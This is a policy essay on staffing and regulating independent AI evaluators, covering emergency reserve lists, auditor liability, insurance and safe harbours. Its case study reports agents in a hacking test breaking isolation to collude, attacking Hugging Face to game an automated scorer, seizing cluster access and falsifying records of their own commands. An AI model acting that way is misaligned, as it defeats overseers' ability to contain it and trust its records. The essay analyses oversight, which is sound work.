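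People like these three are obvious recruits for an independent evaluator because they know how a frontier developer works and have current skills. But an evaluator that hired one of them should keep that person off its OpenAI work, and not only because of any shares or recent responsibilities. Rules on independence mostly guard against auditors who are too friendly, but someone who believes a company fired them unfairly may be too hostile. OpenAI could also easily dismiss even a sound finding from such a person. The three could audit other developers straight away, although those developers might hesitate to open their files to someone whose last employer accused them of mishandling secrets.

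The dispute may also deter developers' current employees from becoming evaluators later. If talking to METR looks like a risk to their careers, fewer of them will get to know the work or the people who do it. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may interact with auditors. The rules could list the topics employees can't discuss, name the approved channels and require both sides to keep their messages. A developer could then check for leaks without searching personal phones, and an employee accused of leaking could point to the record.

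## Emergency entry routes

OpenAI brought in three outside researchers to investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. No public body had certified them for this work or kept a list of people who could do it. Their investigation is the best evidence so far of what an AI emergency requires of evaluators, although it began after the attack had ended.

An emergency entry route lets people start urgent work before they complete the usual steps towards a credential or licence. It can reduce paperwork and waiting time, and it can accept narrower qualifications. For example, someone who will only read transcripts doesn't need to know how to audit a board's minutes. But the organiser still has to know who each person is, have evidence that they can do the task, trust them with secrets and make sure they are independent of the company under review.

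Security is easy to neglect in a hurry. An attacker stole model credits from METR through an app whose code was largely written by AI. A flaw silently disabled the app's login check and exposed the system to the internet for several days, and the attacker then asked an agent on the system for its access key (METR, 2026). An emergency team that hurriedly built a similar tool for browsing a developer's transcripts could expose those transcripts, which would be a much more serious loss than credits.

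### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that faults in the test had made impossible.

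Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, which had contracted Greenblatt from Redwood Research. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work on its premises that evening. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They published their report on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company engaged other advisers, including the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

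The investigators had good access to the records they were allowed to examine. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought, and OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. At their request, OpenAI raised the limit on their use of its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. METR took no payment, but the team used free credits worth about $400,000, which is most of a year's salary at the top of METR's advertised range.

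There was also a lot they couldn't check:

- They couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI had locked it away, from its own researchers as well.
- They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each set of data.
- Their agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs and the full extent of the break-in.
- It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

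The agreed period ended on 13 July. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that agents then gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between 13 and 19 July, so the investigators never examined what may have been the most dangerous part of the incident.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the engagement, and it limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that not wanting to discourage companies from calling in outsiders affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing.

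### What more staff would have changed

The three visits offer some evidence on this, because the team stayed the same while its time and data changed. During the first visit, the investigators had at most about 285 transcripts and received the full message board only late on the last day. They wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. On the second visit, they used mostly the same data to decode files, reconstruct the times of events and search all the transcripts for particular behaviour. More staff could have done some of this during the first visit and saved several days.

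On the third visit, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts, including many that the team hadn't seen. The investigators then found that agents had falsified records of some of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts. A larger team with only the earlier data might have missed how common this was.

Even a large team couldn't have read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. Assuming two million tokens each, or roughly 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours per transcript and about 74 years of full-time work to read them all.

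The investigators therefore relied on AI agents, mostly running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that they had lied. Greenblatt called the effort a "slop-vestigation", according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the human time available was "completely inadequate".

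Extra people would have been most useful for checking the AI's work. Ten people working four eight-hour days could have read about three full transcripts, or compared 960 of the AI's claims with the original records at 20 minutes per check. They could also have studied results that the investigators had no time to absorb. The investigators ran 12 searches for particular behaviour across the full set of transcripts, but couldn't read much of the analysis from three of them, including one that looked for sophisticated evasion of security.

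More staff wouldn't have widened the scope or provided access to the internal model. An emergency route for AI evaluators therefore has to arrange access in advance as well as find people.

### Temporary registration in the pandemic

The closest tested comparison is the temporary registration of health workers in 2020. British law already allowed emergency registration of doctors. Once a minister advises the General Medical Council (GMC) of an emergency, its registrar can temporarily register people who are fit, proper and suitably experienced. The registrar can admit a whole group without assessing each member, attach conditions and revoke a registration at any time. The Coronavirus Act 2020 gave similar powers to the regulators of nurses and of several other health professions.

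The regulators began with people who had left recently and in good standing. In late March 2020, the GMC gave temporary registration to nearly 12,000 doctors who had left its register or given up their licence in the previous three years. They didn't have to apply, and they could opt out. The GMC later extended the limit to six years. The Nursing and Midwifery Council started with nurses and midwives who had left within three years and later extended this to five. It also admitted some overseas nurses who had only a final practical exam left to take.

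Far fewer people returned to work. According to British press reports, about 40,000 former doctors and nurses offered to return, and about 5,000, or one in eight, had jobs by July 2020. The GMC's count of registrations is not comparable with either figure, because it included doctors who had never asked to return. Some retired staff were at high risk from the virus because of their age. Hospitals had also cancelled routine operations and moved their own staff to Covid wards, so they needed less outside help than they had feared. The emergency powers sped up registration, but employers still had to check each person's records, health and training, and find a suitable post.

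After the attacks of 11 September 2001, hospitals in New York struggled to use volunteers whose licences they couldn't quickly verify. Congress then called for the Emergency System for Advance Registration of Volunteer Health Professionals, a network of state systems that check volunteers' identities and credentials before a disaster. The network sorts volunteers into four levels, from people ready to work in a hospital to those with relevant training or experience but no current licence. Registering doesn't oblige volunteers to turn up, or automatically permit them to practise in another state.

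Nobody appears to have compared the error rates of Britain's temporary registrants with those of permanent staff. The lack of a well-known scandal is only weak evidence of safety, since relatively few of the registrants returned to clinical work. The British experience is better evidence about logistics, because it took months to find useful work for the thousands of people who had been registered within days.

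### A design for AI

A minister and a regulator share the decision in Britain, and a similar arrangement would suit AI. California's governor announced proposals in November that would let the state order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. The official who holds the shutdown power could also declare an emergency for evaluators, and the agency that recognises independent verification organisations (IVOs) could then call up reservists. A developer could ask for a declaration but couldn't block one.

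The trigger for emergency entry must cover models still in training or internal tests, because harm can start there, as Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues in a post quoted by Axios. One sensible trigger would be an agent gaining control of a computer outside its test or becoming able to alter the records of its own actions. But California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites at least 80 cyber incidents, and declaring an emergency for each one would make the exception permanent. So the official should also have to find that the usual evaluators can't supply enough people in time.

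The agency would keep a reserve list of people whose identity, skills and interests it had already checked. Suppose an incident needs 12 reservists. If half the people on the list are free at short notice, 60% of those have no conflict of interest with the developer, and 80% of the remainder have current skills for the task, then 24% can serve and the list needs 50 names. At Britain's rate of one in eight, it would need 96. Both numbers are large for a field that may need only a few dozen to a few hundred full-time staff, so many reservists would have to be academics, penetration testers or former evaluators. They would take refresher tests and declare conflicts between incidents, and someone would have to indemnify them.

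Like the American system, the list could have four levels, each with its own limits.

| Level | Evidence needed beforehand | Work allowed in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Recent experience of leading an engagement, and a current proficiency test | Directing a team and signing interim findings |
| Specialist | A proficiency test in one speciality, such as sandboxes | Technical analysis within that speciality |
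| Reader | A test on transcripts with known faults | Checking AI summaries against the original records |
| Remote helper | Proof of identity and references | Work on public material only |

The route relaxes the required breadth of qualification most at the last two levels. An economist who reads carefully could be an excellent reader without being able to build a sandbox. No reservist at any level should repair the developer's live systems or decide when a model may run again.

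The terms of an investigation should be ready too. Six of the seven questions in METR's agreement with OpenAI closely resembled ones METR had already published for this kind of investigation. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. A standard agreement could cover publication, redactions and the right to request more data, so that nobody has to negotiate these terms while agents may still be at large.

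Each lead would supervise about four reservists and recheck a random tenth of their work without seeing their answers first. A reservist who made serious mistakes would go home, and colleagues would redo the affected work.

Emergency status should expire after 30 days unless the agency renews it and publishes the reason. The Hugging Face investigation took 28 days from agreement to publication, so 30 days would be enough for a similar inquiry. Britain's temporary registrations had no fixed limit and ended when the minister advised that the emergency was over. An open-ended term is sensible in a pandemic, whose length nobody can predict, but it could lead an AI developer to rely on emergency staff instead of paying for a full audit. A reservist's passwords and building access should end on the same day as the authorisation, while the duty of confidentiality continues.

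Emergency work shouldn't lead automatically to permanent status. A reservist may have spent the whole period reading one type of transcript, which doesn't show whether they can design an experiment. Reservists who want a full credential should take the ordinary tests, and the certifier could count their emergency work as supervised experience after reviewing a sample of it.

### The first 72 hours

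Imagine that early on a Saturday, a developer discovers that agents in a hacking test have taken over another company's server and can edit some of the developer's logs. The developer's staff stop the agents, cut their network connections and warn the other company. Reservists take no part because they don't know the systems, and waiting for them would give the agents more time.

| Hours | Developer and agency | Reserve team |
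|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | The developer copies its records and reports the incident, and the agency declares an emergency | A coordinator contacts reservists and asks about new conflicts |
| 6–24 | The developer admits the first arrivals and gives them company laptops | Three leads and four specialists take control of a sealed copy of the records |
| 24–48 | Staff answer questions and supply missing data | The full team tests whether the records are complete and begins checking AI summaries |
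| 48–72 | The developer points out factual errors and trade secrets in the draft | The leads give interim findings to the agency and the developer |

The full team has three leads and 12 reservists, enough for three shifts of five people. The specialists seal the records by calculating a digital fingerprint of each file, which will no longer match if anyone changes the file. This can't detect changes the agents made before then, so the specialists also compare the developer's records with the other company's.

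The team should ask for every transcript that matches a simple search, because a selection made by the developer's staff may leave out important ones. It can then check whether the transcripts are complete. On their second visit, the Hugging Face investigators took a random sample of 100 messages, 15 of which concerned the attack, and found the writers of only three of those 15 in their transcripts. OpenAI later found six. If the transcripts had covered 90% of such messages, the chance of finding six or fewer would have been about three in a million. A reserve team could run this check on its second day, before anyone drew conclusions from partial data.

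For the AI analysis, the team should avoid models from the family under investigation. Sending the transcripts to a rival's model could reveal the developer's secrets, so the safest choice is probably a model with public weights, run on the developer's own computers. It may be less capable, which is another reason to have people check its claims.

Seventy-two hours is too little time to work out why the agents behaved as they did. The Hugging Face investigators' first visit lasted about 51 hours and ended without confident conclusions. The interim findings should answer narrower questions, such as whether any agent still has access to an outside system, who else the agents attacked, and which records are missing. "We don't know" would be an acceptable answer to any of these questions, and would give the state a good reason to keep the model switched off. Permanent evaluators would then take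 over the full investigation, with reservists helping for the rest of the 30 days.

If a team with these instructions had asked on 13 July whether agents still had access to anything, it might have noticed the break-in at OpenAI's own cluster, which continued until 19 July. But a reserve can't respond to an incident that the developer hasn't noticed or disclosed, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack by 13 July. The copy of the message board that OpenAI gave investigators dates from 20 July.

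### Clearance and conflicts of interest

The main practical objection is that vetting people for access to secrets may take longer than certifying their skills. Someone can take a transcript-reading test in an afternoon, while a government security clearance can take months. Developers also have their own checks. OpenAI, for example, approves each embedded evaluator individually. If eight developers each had to clear 50 reservists, they would make 400 decisions about people they might never meet, and repeat them as people changed jobs.

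A common background check that all the developers accepted would remove most of this duplication. Each developer could still object to individuals, but would have to do so when they joined the list and give reasons. The reservists would work on company laptops at the developer's premises, which limits what they could take away. Reservists without clearance could help the victim instead. A company in Hugging Face's position has its own logs, which the developer doesn't control and which may show what the agents did after the developer could no longer monitor them.

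Without a law that compels access, some secrets will still be out of reach. OpenAI withheld the internal model from three investigators it had chosen itself, so it would have been very unlikely to give it to 12 strangers.

Reservists may also work for the affected developer or its rivals. Excluding developers' staff from the list would lose some of the best candidates, but including them could mean that an Anthropic engineer reads the raw reasoning of OpenAI's unreleased model. Employees of the affected developer should never serve in its emergency. Employees of its rivals could help the victim or build tools beforehand, but should not have access to the developer's records. This assumes that only one developer is affected. If agents from several companies broke out through the same flaw, conflicts of interest could rule out most of the list.

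Calling up reservists who work for other evaluators could leave those evaluators short of staff. Taking 12 people from an organisation the size of METR would remove about a quarter of its staff, perhaps just as another developer was about to release a model. The agency should limit how many people it takes from any one evaluator and recruit the rest from outside the field.

### What the law provides

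No AI law or formal proposal appears to have an emergency entry route for evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues list eight American laws and bills that concern independent verification organisations (IVOs) or independent audits, and mention no such route in any of them. The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments every six months, a schedule suited to routine work. California's announcement in November described emergency powers over models but none for admitting evaluators. Connecticut's pilot programme, which lets the state select up to five IVOs, would be a convenient place to try an emergency route.

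California's registration law could hinder reservists in an emergency. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct covered audits, and checking whether a developer's containment measures comply with state law might count as one. Reservists could avoid this problem by working under a registered organisation, or the state could create a temporary registration that takes effect when it declares an emergency.

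The European Union's scientific panel, which has had 60 members since 1 June 2026, is the nearest thing to a reserve list. According to TNW, the panel can issue an alert when a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and the alert activates the European Commission's powers to investigate. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. Like a reserve, the panel has a list of independent experts and an official way to trigger action. But it exists to advise the Commission, and membership doesn't show that someone can analyse a sandbox escape at short notice. The Commission could ask which members are willing to be on call, test them on past incidents and agree terms of access with developers.

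The California agency that must publish criteria for IVOs by May 2027 could add a reserve list at the same time. It consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services on its November report, so it already has a partner experienced in calling people out at short notice.

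## Liability and insurance for auditors

An auditor who wrongly passes a dangerous model may have to pay for some of the harm that follows. The size of that risk affects who is willing to do the work. A three-person firm could go bankrupt for overlooking one record, and a retired expert might refuse to return for a single engagement if it could lead to a lawsuit years later. Courts have decided many cases about accountants and product certifiers, which are the closest comparison for AI auditors.

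### Who can sue

The audited company can sue the auditor for breach of contract or careless work. It could claim that a false pass led it to release a model it would otherwise have held back, that a false alarm delayed a profitable release, or that an evaluator leaked its secrets. Auditors often negotiate a clause that limits such claims, for example to the size of the fee, but the clause binds only the company that signed it.

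Outsiders who relied on the report, such as investors, have a harder time suing the auditor than the client does. In the 1992 case Bily v. Arthur Young, investors in a computer maker that went bankrupt sued the accountants who had approved its accounts. California's Supreme Court held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client. Outsiders can still sue over fraud, or over a careless false statement if the auditor meant to influence them in a particular transaction. By the same reasoning, an investor who found an AI audit report online would probably have no claim for carelessness, but a bank might have one if the auditor wrote the report to help the bank decide on a loan.

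People physically injured by a product have a better chance of holding its certifier liable. In 1969 a California appeal court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. In a more recent European case, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that such a certifier has no general duty to inspect the product or make surprise visits, but must act on evidence that something may be wrong. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. An AI auditor that checks only procedures could also be accused of negligence if it failed to act on a warning sign in the records.

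Testing can lead to legal action even if the report contains no errors. An evaluator who tests a public model without the developer's consent may breach its terms of use, and the developer might also invoke anti-hacking or copyright law. If an agent escapes from the evaluator's sandbox and damages someone else's server, the owner can sue the evaluator.

### A false pass and a $1 billion loss

Suppose a developer pays an auditor $1 million to check whether it followed its safety policy before releasing a model. The developer ran the network test on an older version of the model. The auditor never compares the version numbers and reports no serious defect. After the release, criminals use the model to break into a logistics company's network, and the company loses $1 billion. All figures in this example are illustrative.

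To win damages for carelessness, a claimant generally has to prove a duty, a breach of it, causation and a loss.

The auditor clearly owed the developer a duty. The logistics company never saw the report, and its loss is mostly financial, so its claim would probably fail at this first step under California's rule for accountants. A claim would be stronger if the attack had shut down a hospital and injured patients.

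An auditor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of a reasonably competent auditor. Comparing version numbers is basic, so this auditor probably breached the duty by not doing it. Failing to notice that the model was hiding its abilities would probably not be a breach, because there is no reliable way to detect that. In California, a claimant could also compare the auditor's work with the standard operating procedure the auditor published in the state registry. This gives auditors a reason to promise only the checks they will carry out.

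Causation is harder to prove, because the claimant has to show that a correct report would have prevented the loss. The developer might have released the model anyway, since California doesn't require an audit before release. The criminals might also have succeeded with another company's model. If there was an 80% chance that a correct report would have led the developer to restrict the model, and a 60% chance that the criminals would then have failed, the chance that it would have prevented the loss is 48%. A court that requires causation to be more likely than not could therefore reject the claim.

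If the claim survives, the court must decide which losses count and how to divide the blame. An auditor held 10 per cent responsible for a $1 billion loss would owe $100 million, a hundred times a $1 million fee. Some legal systems let a claimant collect the whole amount from any one of the parties at fault, so the auditor could have to pay all of it if the developer can't. Accountants often face this problem because the companies they audited have collapsed. Frontier developers are usually much richer than their evaluators, so victims have more reason to pursue the developer first.

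A precise report also reduces the auditor's exposure to liability. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding from an IVO to specify the version, permitted uses and operating conditions it covers, and what the reviewers left out. Relying on the finding beyond those limits would be unreasonable. In the example, writing down the version number might also have led the auditor to notice the mistake.

### What indemnity insurance covers

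Professional indemnity insurance covers claims that a professional's careless work caused a loss. In the United States it is usually called errors and omissions insurance. The insurer pays damages and legal costs up to a limit, after the policyholder pays an agreed first part of each claim. Under some policies, legal costs count towards the limit, so an auditor with $5 million of cover who spent $2 million on lawyers would have only $3 million left for damages.

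Policies typically exclude fraud and other deliberate wrongdoing. Many also exclude liability for promises that go beyond ordinary professional care, so an auditor who guaranteed that a model was safe might have no cover if it wasn't. Some exclude bodily injury, which could leave an AI auditor without cover for the claims courts are most willing to hear. An evaluator may need separate cyber insurance against losses from an escaped agent or stolen transcripts.

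Most of these policies are written on "claims-made" terms, meaning that the policy in force when someone makes a claim covers it, not the one in force when the auditor made the mistake. Suppose an auditor makes a mistake in an audit finished in June 2027, an attack follows in March 2028, and the victim sues in February 2030. The 2030 policy would cover the claim. If the auditor had retired and cancelled the insurance in 2029, no insurer would pay the claim, even though the auditor was insured when the mistake was made.

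Retiring professionals can fill this gap with run-off cover, which pays for later claims about earlier work. English solicitors' firms must have six years of this cover after they close. An AI auditor might need longer, since California will require registered auditors to keep audit records for at least ten years, according to Mondaq, and either side could use those records in a dispute over an old claim.

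Experts who return to the field can have a related gap in coverage. The evaluator in the earlier example left in August 2025 and came back in November 2026. If she had been an employee, her old employer's policy would normally cover her earlier work as long as the employer kept renewing it. If she had been self-employed and had let her policy lapse, a new one might exclude any work she did before its "retroactive date". She should ask the new insurer to set that date early enough to include her 2025 work.

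A retired bank examiner who returns for one audit could have to pay for years of insurance to cover a few weeks of work. An evaluation organisation can prevent this by employing the examiner for the audit, covering former staff under its policy, and agreeing in writing to maintain that cover.

### How insurers treat AI work

In 2026 an AI auditor can't assume that an ordinary professional policy covers its work. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions. The exclusion removed cover for claims arising from anyone's use, development or deployment of AI. Read literally, it would apply to almost everything an AI auditor does, because every audit concerns somebody's AI. An accounting firm that added AI audits under such a policy could find out only after a claim that they weren't covered.

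Other insurers may cover the work, so auditors need to compare policy wording. The safest policy would name AI evaluation and auditing as insured services and allow for the auditor's own use of AI agents.

Insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject these requests quickly. They also want governments that buy AI systems to require frontier developers to have explicit cover for AI risks. That would help auditors too, because victims would be less likely to turn to them for compensation that a developer couldn't pay. But an insurer that has compensated a victim on a developer's behalf can often sue others who were at fault, including the auditor.

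Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but AI auditing is too new to have many. Suppose an insurer sells an auditor $10 million of cover. If the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount is 0.01%, the insurer should expect to pay $1,000 a year, and if the chance is 1%, $100,000. An insurer that can't tell which chance applies will charge for the higher one or refuse to sell. Blind proficiency tests could help by showing how often an auditor misses defects, which could let careful auditors pay less for cover.

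### What an audit is worth in court

An audit can also help the audited company defend itself. How much it should help was one of the main arguments over California's SB 813. The versions of the bill that CalMatters reproduces became steadily less generous to developers:

- Under the first AI version, certification would have been an affirmative defence. A developer that proved its model was certified when the injury happened could have avoided liability.
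- A later version created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. An injured person could still have won by proving otherwise.
- The enacted law says that an audit done to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A court can consider the audit alongside the other evidence.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill's March 2025 version, described the developer's protection as "civil immunity". Under that version, one mistaken pass from an auditor could have prevented an injured person from recovering anything from the developer, and the auditor would have been the obvious person to sue next.

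According to Mondaq, the exact meaning of the enacted clause is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause refers to an audit having taken place, not to its result, so an injured person could argue that an audit counts against a developer that ignored its warnings. The clause offers the auditor no obvious protection, and SB 813 neither requires IVOs to buy insurance nor makes them immune from claims. It does provide that failing to meet a standard under the law doesn't by itself create liability, which should reassure an evaluator who has a good reason to depart from an outdated method.

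Connecticut has more detailed rules. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot programme for IVOs that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), under the amended bill a company could use a verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only for harms that the state approved the IVO to assess.

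The company loses this benefit if it acted recklessly or worse, materially misled the IVO, or failed to make a correction the IVO required. It also can't use the verification to defend itself against enforcement by the attorney general or a state agency.

In the logistics example, a Connecticut verification might not help the developer. An IVO approved only to assess biological risks would have had no reason to examine hacking. Even if the IVO's approval covered hacking, the company would have to show that the claim concerned property damage and not just lost business. If the developer had knowingly given the IVO records of the wrong version, the court would have to ignore the verification.

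These conditions give developers a reason to be honest with an IVO and fix the problems it finds. California's vaguer clause leaves judges to work out similar limits case by case, so neither developers nor auditors can predict how much an audit will matter.

### The arithmetic of a $1 million audit

Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from auditing one developer and has a 0.1% chance each year of becoming liable for a $1 billion loss. These numbers are illustrative, and real probabilities could be much higher or lower. The expected loss is $1 million a year, which equals the entire fee and leaves nothing for salaries.

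Even if the auditor doubled its fee, an insurer would struggle to cover the risk. At 16 frontier audits a year, the number assumed in the earlier labour estimate, a common fund that collected $1 million per audit would take more than 62 years to reach $1 billion. The chance of at least one loss of that size over ten years would be about 15%. That figure assumes the risks are independent, but if every auditor relied on the same flawed test, discovering the flaw could produce several claims at once.

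A cap on liability makes the risk easier to insure but weakens the auditor's financial reason to be careful. Suppose an extra check costs $20,000 and halves the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss to 0.05%. The check is worthwhile for society because it reduces the expected loss by $500,000. The table shows how much of that saving would go to the auditor.

| Most the auditor can have to pay | Expected cost without the check | Auditor's saving from the check |
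|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| $100 million | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| $10 million | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| $1 million, the size of the fee | $1,000 | $500 |
| Nothing, because of immunity | $0 | $0 |

An auditor who cared only about money would pay for the check in the first two cases and skip it in the others. Auditors also care about their reputations and preventing harm, so the table exaggerates the danger of a low cap. But it shows why a cap equal to the fee, which may look fair to both parties, does little to encourage careful work.

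The table also assumes that the auditor can pay. If a three-person firm has $2 million and no insurance, it can't lose more than $2 million even under unlimited liability, so the check would save it only $1,000. Unlimited liability therefore most affects organisations with a lot to lose, such as Accenture.

### Full liability or immunity

A supporter of full liability can point to professions where penalties were too small or came too late. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl notes that FTX's accountants paid a fine of $745,000 after the cryptocurrency exchange failed. He gives more weight to the credit rating agencies, which rated risky packages of loans as very safe before the 2008 crash. Banks paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere if an agency was too strict. According to Scholl, the penalties took about a decade to arrive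 and never threatened the agencies' survival. A lenient AI auditor might likewise earn fees for years before anyone discovered that it had passed a system that should have failed.

Liability also puts the cost of harm on someone who could have prevented it. Without liability, the victim of a careless audit may have to bear losses that a check costing $20,000 would have avoided.

But full liability could drive out the auditors the field most needs. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, so it can't raise its fees to cover a lawsuit. A small firm might refuse audits involving biological weapons, where an independent check would be most valuable. The remaining firms might fill their reports with disclaimers or avoid the riskiest developers. If a single claim bankrupted one of the few qualified evaluators, every developer would lose access to its staff. Scholl says governments have avoided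 destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left, and the shortage of AI evaluators would make that problem worse.

The extent to which liability improves audits is also uncertain. In Bily, California's Supreme Court doubted that a wider duty to outsiders would make accountants more careful, and worried that they would pay damages far out of proportion to their fault. Auditors see only part of what a company does, and the company has much more control over its products than they do.

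At the other extreme, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, would require large frontier developers to hire federally licensed IVOs. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the IVOs would be "immune from claims of loss from an AI model they have audited". The summary mentions no exceptions. If there is one for wilful misconduct, an auditor who knowingly signed a false report could still have to pay damages, but one who never opened the test records might not.

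Immunity wouldn't free IVOs from all consequences. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would require the lead auditor to certify that the report was accurate and omitted nothing material. If an IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to report this.

The government would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if it found that models the IVO had verified didn't reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The draft lists this separately from failing to follow an approved plan, so even a careful IVO could apparently lose its licence over a failure nobody could have foreseen. Connecticut has a fairer rule, under which the state can withdraw approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to assess and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods.

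Losing a licence can ruin an auditor, but it doesn't compensate victims. Victims could still sue the developer under the House GAAIA discussion draft, which preserves ordinary common-law claims. Many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass the House, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026).

The EU's AI Act instead requires notified bodies, which check high-risk products, to have "appropriate" liability insurance unless their member state assumes the liability or does the assessment itself. The Act sets no minimum amount. Insurance makes it more likely that a victim will receive something, and an insurer can insist on basic precautions, such as comparing version numbers. But if no insurer will sell the coverage, auditors who are required to have it cannot work.

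Germany offers a precedent for combining insurance with a cap. Accountants who audit listed companies there owe at most €16 million per audit for ordinary carelessness, but the cap doesn't cover deliberate misconduct. A similar cap for AI auditors could be high enough to encourage care but low enough to insure. With a $100 million cap, the expected cost in the example is $100,000, or a tenth of the fee, before the insurer adds its expenses and profit. A small firm would need help to buy that much cover, perhaps through a state-backed pool. The developer should remain liable for the rest of the loss, and the cap shouldn't protect an auditor who lied or knowingly skipped essential checks.

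Letting developers promise to pay any claims against their auditors would be a mistake. American securities regulators don't consider a financial auditor independent if its client agrees to indemnify it for the auditor's own negligence. An AI auditor with such a promise would have less reason to be careful and more reason to keep the developer happy.

### Safe harbours for testing

A safe harbour protects people from legal action if they follow certain rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, if the auditor follows established best practice. They also want the rules to avoid a "liability gap", in which someone suffers harm and nobody is responsible for it.

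For example, a developer should not be able to sue an evaluator for bypassing a public model's safeguards to test whether it will help with hacking. To qualify for this protection, the evaluator might have to use a closed test environment, collect no more private data than necessary and report serious flaws to the developer before publishing them. If the evaluator's agent escaped and damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital should still be able to claim compensation.

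Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and because it focuses on security flaws, it is poorly suited to someone who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. A developer can offer some further protection by promising not to sue evaluators who follow published rules, but it could withdraw the promise after an embarrassing report. Protection in law would be more reliable, particularly for evaluators who work without a developer's invitation.

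### Indemnity in an emergency

Reservists who join an emergency investigation have no time to negotiate insurance. Suppose one of them misses a message showing that an agent still controls an outside server, the state then lets the developer restart its model, and the attack resumes. The reservist may have read transcripts for only two days but could face a claim years later.

Britain and the United States protected health workers from liability in different ways during the Covid-19 pandemic. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 let the government indemnify health workers for clinical negligence in pandemic-related work where they had no other cover. An injured patient could still claim, and the state would pay. The American PREP Act made people who gave Covid vaccines and certain treatments immune from most claims, except for wilful misconduct, and a federal programme could compensate patients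 for serious injuries.

The British approach suits AI reservists better, because it protects them without taking away the victim's claim. The state would pay for honest mistakes in the tasks it had authorised, however late the claim arrived, so reservists wouldn't need run-off cover. It wouldn't pay for deliberate leaks or for unauthorised work, such as a transcript reader trying to repair the developer's live systems. The state could recover its costs from the developer whose model caused the emergency. Reservists should receive the terms in writing when they join the list, since few will read them carefully once called to an incident.

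## Whether fast recruitment lowers standards

Adding training places, bringing back experts and indemnifying reservists would all put more people on AI audits, and some of them would miss defects that an experienced auditor would catch. But experienced auditors also issue false passes, sometimes because the client has made clear that it wants a pass. If the field blames newcomers for every bad audit, it may restrict hiring when it should instead change who chooses the auditor.

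### Three causes of a bad audit

In the earlier example of the $1 billion loss, a developer ran the network test on an older version of its model, and the auditor passed it anyway. That could happen in several ways:

- The auditor is new and doesn't know to compare version numbers.
- The auditor notes the mismatch, but a supervisor with nine reports to approve that week signs without reading the notes.
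- Both of them notice the mismatch but leave it out, because the developer replaced its last auditor after a similar finding.

Training the new auditor and reducing the supervisor's workload would help, unless both already knew about the mismatch and kept quiet. Fast recruitment leads to inexperience and overstretched supervision, but clients can shop for lenient auditors even in a field that hasn't hired anyone for years.

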